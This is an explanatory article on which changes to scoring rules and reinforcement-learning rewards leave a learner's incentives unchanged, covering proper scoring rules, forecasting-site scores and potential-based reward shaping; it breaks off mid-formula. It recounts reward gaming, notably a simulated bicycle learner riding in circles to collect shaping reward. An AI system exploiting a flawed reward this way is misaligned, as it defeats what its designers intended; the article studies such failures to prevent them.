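# Changes to a training signal that leave the learner's incentives unchanged: scoring rules, reward shaping and what a learned reward can tell us

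## What does it mean for a change to leave a learner's incentives unchanged?

A training signal is a number that a machine-learning procedure trains a system to make large. For a program that forecasts the weather, the signal is a score that compares the forecast with the weather that followed. For a program that plays a game, steers a robot or writes text, it is often a reward, and training on rewards is called reinforcement learning. People often alter training signals by adding bonuses or penalties or by changing the scale. Most of these changes affect what the system learns to do, but some provably do not. A forecaster's score can include any added term that depends only on what happened, and a reinforcement learner's reward can include an added discounted difference between numbers attached to successive states. Both results rest on one principle, and stating it requires a few definitions.

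### A robot at a junction

Suppose a delivery robot starts each day at a junction with two roads. The short road takes one move and leads to the depot with probability 0.8 and into a ditch with probability 0.2. The long road takes two moves and always leads to the depot. The robot earns a reward of 10 for reaching the depot and nothing otherwise.

This is a small Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions. It has states (the junction, a halfway point on the long road, the depot, the ditch), actions the learner can take in each state, transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state after each action, and a reward for each transition. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the chances of the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

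A policy is a rule that gives the learner's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, here a day, with later rewards multiplied by powers of a discount factor γ. With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives one move later counts nine tenths as much. Because the return depends partly on chance, a policy's value is its expected return, the average of the possible returns weighted by their probabilities. The short road is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The long road gives no reward on the first move and 10 on the next, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. A robot that chooses between them by tossing a fair coin gets 8.5 on average.

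An incentive is the way a training signal ranks the learner's options by expected value. The signal above gives the robot an incentive to take the long road, whether or not training produces a robot that takes it. The ranking is also distinct from the size of the rewards. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* points out that two reward functions can rank all policies identically while their values are arbitrarily far apart, or rank every pair of policies in opposite ways while their values are arbitrarily close. For example, rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for reaching the depot are nearly equal, but they rank reaching it and not reaching it in opposite orders.

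### Four grades of "unchanged"

With only two options, a ranking can hardly change except by flipping, so we add a third option at the junction. The robot can stay parked for the day, for a return of 0. The table shows the expected return of each option under the original signal and under three alterations: a bonus of 8.5 for staying parked, a doubling of every reward, and a fee of 20 on the day's first decision, whatever it is.

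| Signal | Long road | Short road | Stay parked | Chance that a noisy learner takes the long road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 8 | 0 | 73% |
| Bonus of 8.5 for parking | 9 | 8 | 8.5 | 51% |
| All rewards doubled | 18 | 16 | 0 | 88% |
| Fee of 20 on the first decision | −11 | −12 | −20 | 73% |

A change meets this grade if it keeps the **same ranking of all policies**, including those that choose at random. Doubling the rewards does this, and so does the fee. The parking bonus does not, because staying parked used to score 0, below the short road's 8, and now scores 8.5.

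The parking bonus does meet the weaker standard of keeping the **same set of best policies**, because the long road is still the only best choice. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the two standards separately and note that the same ranking implies the same best policies. The robot example shows that two rewards can have the same best policies but rank the others differently. This can also happen without a contrived bonus. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a general transformation of rewards that always keeps the best policies but can reorder the rest.

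The order of the policies below the best one matters only if the learner might fail to find the best one. Suppose the robot rarely tries the long road during training and never learns how good it is. It is then left to choose between the short road and the parking space, and the bonus makes it prefer the worse one. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) suggest preserving the whole order because practical algorithms often aren't guaranteed to find the best policy.

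**Same behaviour from a noisy learner.** Some learners never settle on a single action and only choose better actions more often. The usual model is the Boltzmann-rational policy, which gives each action a probability proportional to exp(βA). A is the action's advantage, which is how much better it is than the best policy's average behaviour in the same state, and β sets how strongly the learner favours better actions. Only differences between actions affect the probabilities, so the fee doesn't change them, but doubling the rewards does. With β = 1, the long road's lead of 1 over the short road gives odds of e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1. Doubling that lead to 2 raises the odds to about 7.4 to 1. This standard is therefore stricter than requiring the same ranking, which doubling the rewards preserves.

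Noisy learners arise in practice. Developers who train language models usually subtract from the reward a penalty for drifting away from the starting model (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025, *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*). With the standard form of this penalty, the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp(reward ÷ penalty weight), then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Doubling the reward without changing the penalty therefore changes the best policy.

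A stricter requirement is the **same course of training**, where every update to the learner comes out as before. Even the fee fails this test. Consider a learner that starts with an estimate of 0 for each option's worth, always picks the option with the highest estimate, and then moves that estimate part of the way towards the reward it received. If it tries the short road first and reaches the depot without a fee, that road's estimate rises above 0 and stays there, so the learner never tries anything else. With the fee, every first attempt gives a negative reward, so the untried options at 0 look better and the learner tries them all. Wiewiora proved a general version of this in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. Adding a difference of potentials to the reward leads to the same updates as leaving the reward alone and adding the potential to the starting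 estimates. For the robot, charging a fee of 20 is equivalent to starting the three estimates at 20 instead of 0.

### The constant-expectation principle

What the fee has, and the parking bonus lacks, is that it costs the same whatever the robot does. In general, an added term is harmless if its expected total is the same under every policy. To prove it, write J(π; R) for the expected return of policy π under reward R, and suppose the added term F has the same expected discounted total C under every policy. Then, for every π,

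J(π; R + F) = J(π; R) + J(π; F) = J(π; R) + C,

because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Every policy's worth shifts by C, and no comparison between two policies changes.

The added term can vary, as long as its expectation is the same for every policy. If the robot gets an extra reward of 5 on rainy days, and the chance of rain is 30%, its returns will vary with the weather, but every policy will gain 1.5 on average. The ranking of policies stays the same as long as the robot can neither influence the weather nor choose which days to work.

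The condition is also stricter in one respect, because the total change over the episode has to be constant, and a constant change per move does not ensure that. Suppose we subtract 2 from the robot's reward for every move, counting the decision to stay parked as one move. The short road takes one move, so its total drops from 8 to 6. The long road takes two, and the second subtraction is discounted to 1.8, so its total drops from 9 to 9 − 2 − 1.8 = 5.2. The robot now does better by taking the short road instead of the long one.

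Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, show that the converse also holds for any term F that leaves the set of best policies unchanged whatever reward it is added to. If the reward is zero everywhere, all policies tie for best. They must still tie after F is added, so F must have the same expected total under all of them. By the one-line proof, F then preserves the whole ranking of policies as well.

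So when a term carries this guarantee for every reward, keeping the same best policies is equivalent to keeping the same ranking. The two can differ only when the term preserves the best policies for some rewards but not others, as the parking bonus does. The long road remains the best choice when the reward at the depot is 10. If that reward were 9, the long road would be worth 8.1, and the robot would do best to stay where it is and collect 8.5.

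### Changes of scale

Multiplying every reward by a positive constant a multiplies every expected return by a, which also preserves the ranking. A negative constant reverses the ranking, and zero makes all expected returns equal. Together with the constant-expectation principle, this means that any positive affine transformation of J, aJ + C with a > 0, preserves the ranking.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found the same two freedoms in 1944, in a theory of rational choice that did not involve learning. The theory concerns preferences over lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives their conditions: the person can compare any two lotteries, the comparisons are transitive, a lottery that ranks between two others ties with some mixture of them, and mixing two lotteries with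 the same third one does not reverse their order. If preferences meet these conditions, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks lotteries the same way. This function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, so its zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for a temperature scale.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows why nothing more can vary. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a holiday in Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok has to be 3/4. If they are set at 1 and 5 instead, Bangkok has to be 4. Each value on the new scale is four times the old value plus one.

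Policies that choose at random serve as the lotteries. A robot that takes the long road with probability 8/9 and otherwise stays parked has an expected return of 8, which ties with the short road. Any change that preserves the ranking of all policies must preserve this tie, so the new values of the long road and of parking determine the new value of the short road. Cutting only the short road's value from 8 to 1 would keep the three plain options in order, at 9, 1 and 0, but the random policy would still return 8 and now beat the short road. A ranking of all policies therefore contains information about how much better one option is than another, which a ranking of the plain options does not.

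The analogy is limited because, according to *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, some of von Neumann and Morgenstern's assumptions fail in reinforcement learning. Their theorem therefore does not show that rewards can express every reasonable preference. The uniqueness argument still holds because it requires only that policies are ranked by expected value.

### Why the distinction matters in practice

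Designers mostly want this freedom so they can speed up training. A learner rewarded only for final success can go a long time without any signal, so designers add intermediate rewards as hints, a practice called reward shaping. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to hints that were not differences of a potential.

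Researchers still use potential-based shaping. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) applies potentials that estimate how close a state is to the goal. In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a potential for language models based on how much text remains to be written, but they leave reinforcement-learning trials to later work. Added rewards that are not derived from a potential lack the guarantee that incentives stay unchanged. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) studies reward terms that language models wrote freely, and cautions that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer episodes.

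Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, and Skalse and Abate distinguish two uses for the result. One is imitation, where any reward that produces the right behaviour will do. The other is learning about the observed agent's goals, where a term that doesn't affect behaviour can mislead. Someone who found the fee of 20 in the robot's reward might take it for an aversion to the junction. But the robot starts at the junction every morning and incurs the fee whatever it does next, so the fee doesn't affect any of its choices.

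An analyst can answer some questions without identifying the true reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) works with a family of rewards that explain the observed behaviour equally well. Switching between these rewards changes every policy's value by the same amount, provided the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay fixed. That change cancels when the analyst subtracts one policy's value from another's, so any reward in the family can be used to work out how much better one policy is than another.

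## Which terms can be added to a forecaster's score?

A training signal for a forecaster ranks the reports she could make. Suppose a weather service asks for the probability of rain tomorrow, and its forecaster believes it is 0.7. She can report 0.7 or any other probability, and she gets her score once the day is over. By the constant-expectation principle, the service can add any term to her score whose expected value is the same whatever she reports. These are exactly the terms that depend only on the weather.

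### Scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule is a function S(p, x) that gives the score of a forecaster who reported the distribution p when outcome x occurs. If her true belief is q, her expected score is S(p; q) = Σ q(x)S(p, x), summed over the outcomes. The rule is proper if S(q; q) ≥ S(p; q) for every p and q, so that no report has a higher expected score than the honest one. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score.

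The obvious rule, which scores a forecaster by the probability she gave to what happened, is not proper. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, shows this with the chance of rolling a six. A forecaster who honestly reports 17% scores 0.72 on average, while one who reports 5% scores 0.80.

Two standard rules avoid the problem. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is −(p − x)², where p is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. If the forecaster believes the event has probability q, her expected score is −(p − q)² − q(1 − q). Her report affects only the first term, which is largest at p = q. The logarithmic score is ln p(x), the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. Its expected value changes with p at the rate q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above q, so it is also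 largest at p = q.

Statisticians write the Brier score in several ways. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) adds 1 to it. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) uses a version that is twice as large when there are two outcomes. Neither these choices nor some much larger changes affect what a forecaster should report.

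### The outcome-only theorem

If S is proper, then so is cS(p, x) + h(x), for any positive constant c and any function h of the outcome. The expected value of the new score is

cS(p; q) + Σ q(x)h(x),

and the second sum does not contain p, so by the constant-expectation principle the whole order of reports stays as it was, with the honest one on top.

The sum contains q, so a forecaster who thinks rain is likely expects more from a rain bonus than one who doesn't. But each forecaster compares reports using her own belief, so her expected bonus is the same whatever she reports. The proof also requires that her report not change the chance of rain.

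The converse also holds. Suppose that, at every belief q, the expected scores of two rules differ by an amount k(q) that does not depend on the report. If a forecaster is certain that outcome x will occur, her expected score is the score at x, so the two rules' scores at x differ by the value of k at that belief, whatever she reports. Call this value h(x). The same argument applies to every outcome, so the rules differ by a term that depends only on the outcome.

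In the next example, it rains on one day in five, so the service subtracts the score of a fixed forecast of 0.2. This adds 1.609 if it rains and 0.223 if it stays dry. The table gives the results for the forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7.

| Report | Log score if it rains | Log score if dry | Expected log score | Expected score after subtracting the 0.2 forecast's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
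| 0.7 | −0.357 | −1.204 | −0.611 | 0.583 |
| 0.9 | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.765 | 0.429 |

Both expected scores rise by 0.7 × 1.609 + 0.3 × 0.223 = 1.194, so exaggerating still lowers her expected score by 0.154.

### The curve behind every proper rule

That cost has a geometric meaning. Let G(q) = S(q; q) be what an honest forecaster with belief q expects to earn. John McCarthy, better known for designing the programming language Lisp, found in 1956 that G determines a proper rule, and Leonard Savage developed the result in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery later gave a rigorous version. For a yes-or-no event it reads

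S(p, 1) = G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p) and S(p, 0) = G(p) − pG′(p),

where G is convex, meaning that it never curves downwards, and G′ is its slope. (At a corner, any slope that keeps the line below the curve will do.) The rule is strictly proper when G has no straight stretches.

Weighting the two scores by q and 1 − q gives an expected score of G(p) + (q − p)G′(p). This is the height at q of the line that touches the curve G at p. Lines that touch a convex curve lie on or below it, so no report earns more than G(q), which the honest report earns. Conversely, every proper rule has this form. Under such a rule, the expected score for a fixed report p is a straight line in q. Honesty is best, so the honest report's expected score, G(q), is the height of the highest line at q, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines is convex. The line for report p meets that edge at q = p, so it touches G there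 and has the form above.

The gap between the curve and the line is the divergence,

d(p, q) = G(q) − G(p) − (q − p)G′(p),

which is what a forecaster with belief q loses by reporting p. For the Brier score it is (p − q)². For the log score it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and the 0.154 above is one value of it.

A term that depends only on the outcome adds qh(1) + (1 − q)h(0) to G. This sum is a straight line in q, so at each q it shifts the curve and all its touching lines by the same amount, and the gaps between them stay the same. The factor c multiplies every gap.

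McCarthy used this freedom to design a contract. In a letter about the 1956 paper, McCarthy (1981) recalled asking how to pay a weatherman who can run costly experiments before giving advice, so that he runs the ones his employer would choose if the employer paid for them. McCarthy's solution was in effect to sell the weatherman the business and add a side bet on the weather that was fair at the odds before any experiment.

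The side bet h depends only on the outcome, so it also leaves the value of experimenting unchanged. The beliefs a forecaster might hold after an experiment average out to her current belief, and the expected value of h is linear in belief, so she expects the same from h whether or not she experiments. The factor c can change whether she experiments, because doubling the score doubles her gain from better information while the cost of the experiment stays the same.

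### Same honest report, different penalties

Every strictly proper rule makes the honest report the unique best one, so switching between such rules leaves the best report unchanged, whatever the forecaster believes, but can change the order of the others. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of an event with a true probability of 0.7 and two forecasters who report 0.9 and 0.51. The table shows how far each falls short of an honest forecaster on average under three strictly proper rules. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by the length of the vector of reported probabilities, √(p² + (1 − p)²).

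| Rule | Shortfall of the 0.9 report | Shortfall of the 0.51 report | Better report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.0400 | 0.0361 | 0.51 |
| Logarithmic | 0.154 | 0.074 | 0.51 |
| Spherical | 0.033 | 0.049 | 0.9 |

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited observations. They call two rules "equivalent" only when one equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus a term that depends only on the outcome.

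Witkowski and colleagues prove that two smooth, strictly proper rules for yes-or-no events always rank reports the same way only if the rules are equivalent. They first use the two freedoms to rescale each rule so that a perfect forecast of a sure event scores 1 and the lowest point of G is 0. If the two G curves still differ, then for some true probability, two reports tie under one rule but not under the other. The proof needs no lotteries over reports, because comparing reports across different beliefs shows how much better one is than another, as random policies did for the robot's options.

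The curvature of G, apart from its overall scale, is the one thing the two freedoms cannot alter, because two curves with the same curvature everywhere differ by a straight line. Mark Schervish's 1989 representation, which Gneiting and Raftery restate, gives curvature a practical meaning. Suppose each person takes a precaution if the forecast exceeds their own threshold t. Reporting p instead of q misleads only those whose thresholds lie between the two, and the curvature at t is the weight the rule gives to people with that threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score's weight is 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at one half and about 101 at 1%.

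A forecaster who believes 5% but reports 1% loses 0.0016 under the Brier score, the same as if she believed 45% but reported 41%. Under the log score, she loses 0.041 in the first case and 0.003 in the second. Metaculus chose the log score over the Brier score for this sensitivity near 0% and 100%, because forecasting consequential unlikely events is one of its main goals.

Which terms can be added also depends on whether they must preserve the full order of reports or only keep honesty a best report. If honesty only has to remain a best report, the added term can depend on the report. For example, a service can add a Brier score to a log score, because the sum of two proper rules is proper. This is consistent with Jenner and colleagues' converse of the constant-expectation principle, which relies on the added term preserving the ties under a reward of zero. A rule that always gives a score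 of zero is proper and ties all reports, but adding a Brier score breaks the tie. A term that must also preserve all ties can depend only on the outcome.

### Subtracting a baseline or the scores of others

Raw log scores for yes-or-no questions are never positive and are hard to read, so forecasting sites often subtract a baseline score. Forbes (2012), in *Compatible Weighted Proper Scoring Rules*, shows that subtracting the score of a fixed forecast r gives an equivalent rule whose curve G has its lowest point, zero, at r. An honest forecaster's expected score is then the divergence between r and her belief. In the rain example, this is the 0.583 in the table.

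Metaculus' Baseline score for yes-or-no questions is 100 × (ln p(x) − ln 0.5)/ln 2, where p(x) is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. The score is 0 if that probability was 50% and 100 if it was 100%. In the site's example, a forecaster who thinks the probability of an event is 80% expects a score of +28 if she reports 80%, +21 if she reports 90% and −34 if she reports 99%.

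Metaculus's Peer score subtracts the average log score of everyone else on the same question from the forecaster's own log score and multiplies the difference by 100. This compensates for the difficulty of questions, since a hard question lowers everyone's log score. The subtracted amount depends on the other forecasters' reports as well as the outcome, but those reports are outside her control, provided her own report does not influence them. Witkowski and colleagues prove that honest reporting stays optimal under this kind of subtraction even if she thinks the others know more than she does. Some prediction markets similarly pay traders according to the difference between the score of a new report and the score of the one before it.

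The guarantee covers what a forecaster reports, but not her choice of whether to report at all. *Scoring Rules*, a page on the Alignment Forum, points out that scoring people against the community's average Brier score encourages them to answer only questions on which they think they know more than the community. A forecaster who skips a question gets zero with nothing subtracted, so the subtracted term no longer has the same expected value for all her options.

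### Dividing by something that depends on the outcome

Meteorologists often use a skill score, which subtracts a reference forecast's average score from the forecaster's and divides the result by the difference between a perfect score and the reference's. It is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one that only matches the reference. Subtracting the reference's score doesn't change the forecaster's incentives, but that score depends on the weather, so the division gives some outcomes more weight than others.

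Suppose we multiply a strictly proper score S(p, x) by a weight w(x). A forecaster who believes q and reports p then expects a score of Σ q(x)w(x)S(p, x), which is proportional to the expected unweighted score of someone whose belief is proportional to q(x)w(x). Because S is strictly proper, the forecaster's best report is that distorted belief, which equals q for every q only if w is constant.

The distortion can be large when a Brier skill score covers a single day. With the 0.2 forecast as the reference, the reference's squared error is 0.64 if it rains and 0.04 if it doesn't, so the same forecasting error counts 16 times as much on a dry day. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7 maximizes her expected score by reporting about 0.13. Over many days the distortion shrinks, because one day hardly changes the divisor. If the reference's squared errors on 99 other days add up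 to 15.84, the expected total when it rains on a fifth of days, her best report is about 0.69. Gneiting and Raftery describe skill scores as generally improper, and credit Allan Murphy with showing in 1973 that the gain from misreporting becomes negligible for the Brier skill score as the number of independent forecasts grows.

Scoring only some cases is also a form of weighting, with a weight of 1 for the scored cases and 0 for the rest. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) examines the practice of judging forecasters only on extreme events that occurred. If a service scores storm forecasts only on days with storms, a forecaster scores best by predicting a storm every day.

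Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the time a question is open, and some questions close early if the event happens. In its example, Alex has a 20% chance of being fired this week and, failing that, a 5% chance at the end of the year. If the site averaged only over the time until the question resolved, honest forecasts would earn 36 points on average, while reporting 99% this week and 5% afterwards would earn 68. This is because a "yes" this week would put all the weight on this week's forecast, while a later resolution would give it only 1/52 of the weight. Metaculus therefore scores the time after an early close as zero and always divides by the full year. Honest forecasts then earn 56 points on average, and the exaggerated forecast earns 48.

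### Paying by rank

Contests often give a prize to whoever has the highest total score. Even if the scores are strictly proper, a forecaster's payment is not a positive multiple of her score plus a term that depends only on the outcome, because it jumps when one total passes another and is flat everywhere else. Witkowski and colleagues describe one forecaster who believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and another who believes it is 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports something above 0.9, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* finds in a general model that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate towards zero or one.

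Real contestants do act on this. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games, held on the data-science site Kaggle, told the organisers that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

If a contest picks its winner without randomness, some dishonest report must do as well as the honest one, whatever score the contest uses. Witkowski and colleagues observe that this is because a forecaster has infinitely many possible reports, but the contest has only finitely many possible results for her. They therefore choose the winner by lottery. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and each of n forecasters has a winning chance of 1/n, plus 1/n times her score minus the average of the others' scores. The chances add up to one, and each is a positive multiple of the forecaster's own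 score plus terms she can't influence.

Here too, division would spoil the incentive. Suppose the organisers instead made each forecaster's chance of winning equal to her share of the total score. Consider a forecaster who believes the event has probability 0.5 and whose only rival always reports 1, with both scored by 1 − (p − x)². If the event does not happen, the rival scores 0 and she wins for certain with any report below 1. Her report therefore affects her chance only if the event happens, so she gains by raising it towards 1. Reporting 0.8 instead of 0.5 raises her chance of winning from 71% to 74%. Under the additive lottery, the same exaggeration lowers it from 62.5% to 58%.

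However, the best forecaster often loses, because no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n in a contest with n forecasters. For contests with many events, Witkowski and colleagues propose running a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 1 as the number of events grows. Honest reporting remains the best strategy as long as forecasters treat the events as independent.

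Metaculus accepts a small distortion instead. According to its *Scores FAQ*, a tournament divides its prize money in proportion to the square of each forecaster's summed Peer scores, forecasters with negative sums get nothing, and this rule is "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions. If each of n independent questions brings a score with mean m and variance v, the expected square of the sum is n²m² + nv. The second term rewards a forecaster for taking risks, but its share of the total shrinks as n increases because the first term grows faster. With m = 5 and v = 2,500, the second term makes up 91% of the expected square over 10 questions and 9% over 1,000.

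## Which terms can be added to a reward when decisions come in sequence?

A forecaster can't change the weather, so a weather service can pay her any bonus when it rains without giving her a reason to misreport. But a learner that makes decisions in sequence influences what happens next, and a bonus for reaching some state gives it a reason to go there. Fewer terms can therefore be added without changing its incentives, as an early experiment with a simulated bicycle showed.

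### The bicycle that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. On each lap it collected rewards while riding towards the goal and lost nothing while riding away.

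Suppose every move gives a reward of −1, and every move towards the goal adds 4. One move forward and one move back then give a total of 3 − 1 = 2, so a learner that does not discount the future can earn more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. If every move away from the goal also subtracts 4, the learner loses the extra reward for any progress it undoes, and the two moves total −2, just as they would without the extra rewards and penalties.

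### The shaping theorem

In 1999, Ng and colleagues turned this remedy into a general rule. A potential is any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, such as its closeness to a goal. Potential shaping adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. They proved that this leaves the best policies unchanged, whatever the potential, the original reward and the environment.

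For the proof, we add up the shaping terms along a path through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, with the usual discounting:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)].

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and so on along the path. Only the boundary term, γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), remains. If the process never ends, γ is below 1, and Φ is bounded, then γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows, and the total is −Φ(s₀). The learner doesn't choose where it starts, so every policy's expected return changes by the same amount. By the constant-expectation principle, shaping preserves the whole ranking of policies.

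The same sum can start from any state, so shaping lowers the value of a state s, and of each action in s, by Φ(s) under every policy. The differences between the actions' values stay the same, so a Boltzmann-rational learner also behaves as before. Ng and colleagues added that a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. The fee of 20 on the delivery robot's first decision is potential shaping with a potential of 20 at the junction and 0 everywhere else.

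For example, a learner in state A can quit for a reward of 0.5 or move to state B, where finishing gives 1. With γ = 0.9, quitting returns 0.5 and continuing returns 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Now let Φ(A) = 2 and Φ(B) = 5, with a potential of zero after quitting or finishing. The shaped reward for quitting is 0.5 + 0 − 2 = −1.5. Moving to B gives 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 and finishing then gives 1 + 0 − 5 = −4, for a return of 2.5 − 0.9 × 4 = −1.1. Both returns have dropped by Φ(A) = 2, so continuing is still better by 0.4.

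Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that every move around a loop can earn shaping reward, contrary to a common misreading. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the potential is −10 everywhere except at the goal, where it is 0. Each move that doesn't reach the goal then earns 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1, so a cyclist who circles forever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A cyclist who rides into the goal in one move also collects 0 + 10 = 10, and circling earns no more shaping reward than anything else the cyclist could do.

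The theorem had a precursor in operations research. According to *Reward Shaping* (2023), a set of online notes, Porteus published a similar result in 1975 as the "transformation method", along with changes to the transition probabilities that also preserve the best policy. The notes trace the idea of shaping to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who in 1938 proposed teaching animals complex behaviour by guiding them through simple actions.

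### Why no other term is safe in every environment

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any added term without the potential form changes the best policy for some environment and some original reward. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) shows why with a three-state construction.

From a state s, let the learner either go directly to an end state e or take a detour through a state m. The added term pays F(s, e) on the direct route and F(s, m) + γF(m, e) on the detour. Call the detour's advantage Δ, so that

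Δ = F(s, m) + γF(m, e) − F(s, e).

We can give the direct route an original reward of Δ/2 and the detour nothing. If Δ is positive, the direct route is better by Δ/2 under the original reward but worse by Δ/2 once we add F. If Δ is negative, the detour is better under the original reward, and the direct route is better once we add F.

So F is safe in every environment only if Δ = 0 for every choice of s and m, which means F(s, m) = F(s, e) − γF(m, e). If we define Φ(s) = −F(s, e), this becomes F(s, m) = γΦ(m) − Φ(s), which is the potential form.

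With γ = 0.9, a bonus of 1 for every move adds 1.9 to the detour's return and 1 to the direct route's, so Δ = 0.9. If the original returns are 0.45 for the direct route and 0 for the detour, the bonus changes them to 1.45 and 1.9, and the learner takes the detour instead.

The converse depends on letting the environment vary. The same bonus is harmless in a game that always lasts exactly ten moves, because every policy collects it ten times. Ng and colleagues say that other terms may lead to worse policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". The theorem means only that no other form comes with a guarantee when the designer knows nothing about the environment, though, as Bahrpeyma points out, readers sometimes take it to mean that every useful hint must have the potential form. The original proof also assumed great freedom in the possible transitions, and *Reward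 Shaping* credits Jenner and colleagues with a similar converse that assumes less.

### Where an episode ends

The proof above assumed that the process runs forever, but most training uses episodes that end. If a path ends after n moves, the whole boundary term, γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), remains, and the learner's actions can affect both the final state sₙ and the number of moves n. The example with states A and B avoided this problem because both ends had a potential of zero. The table shows what happens otherwise, still with Φ(A) = 2 and Φ(B) = 5.

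| Potential after quitting | Potential after finishing | Return from quitting | Return from finishing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.1 | Finish |
| 4 | 0 | 2.1 | −1.1 | Quit |
| 5 | 5 | 3.0 | 2.95 | Quit |

With a potential of 4 after quitting, the learner gets an extra 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 for quitting, and nothing later offsets it because the episode ends. If the process continued forever in the quit state, each further step would change the reward by 0.9 × 4 − 4 = −0.4. With discounting, these changes add up to −4, which is −3.6 when discounted by one more move and so cancels the extra 3.6.

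Giving both endings the same potential does not solve the problem when γ is below 1, because the learner collects the final potential sooner if it quits. In the last row, the learner gains 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 by quitting and 0.81 × 5 = 4.05 by finishing.

Grześ (2017) identified this gap in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* and gave an example with two goals. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has no reward and a potential of 1,000. A learner one move away from both receives 100 + 10γ for reaching the first and 1,000γ for reaching the second, so it prefers the goal with no reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

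He solves this by setting the potential to zero at the state where an episode stops, even if a time limit cuts the episode short. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. Without discounting, any constant potential shared by all stopping states would also work.

Grześ had earlier suggested leaving the shaping term out of the last move, but this does not work because the learner keeps the shaping reward from earlier moves. In the example with A and B, quitting would return 0.5 and finishing would return 2.5 + 0.9 = 3.4. If quitting returned 1 instead, it would be better under the original reward, but the shaped learner would still go on to B.

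### Matching discounts and changing potentials

The cancellation also requires the shaping term to use the same discount factor as the return. If the term uses g instead of γ, each intermediate state s on the path adds a discounted (g − γ)Φ(s) to the return. A designer who adds the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) has set g to 1, and so rewards the learner for passing through states with high potential.

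In the example, the plain difference leaves an extra 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 at B, so finishing returns −0.6 instead of −1.1, while quitting still returns −1.5. The extra 0.5 happens to favour the right choice here. But if quitting gave a reward of 1, it would return −1 after shaping, which is less than the −0.6 from finishing, although quitting is better under the original reward (1 versus 0.9).

The potential itself can change during training. Designers may want this because they often improve their estimate of how promising a state is as the learner gathers experience. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee survives if the shaping term is

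γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s),

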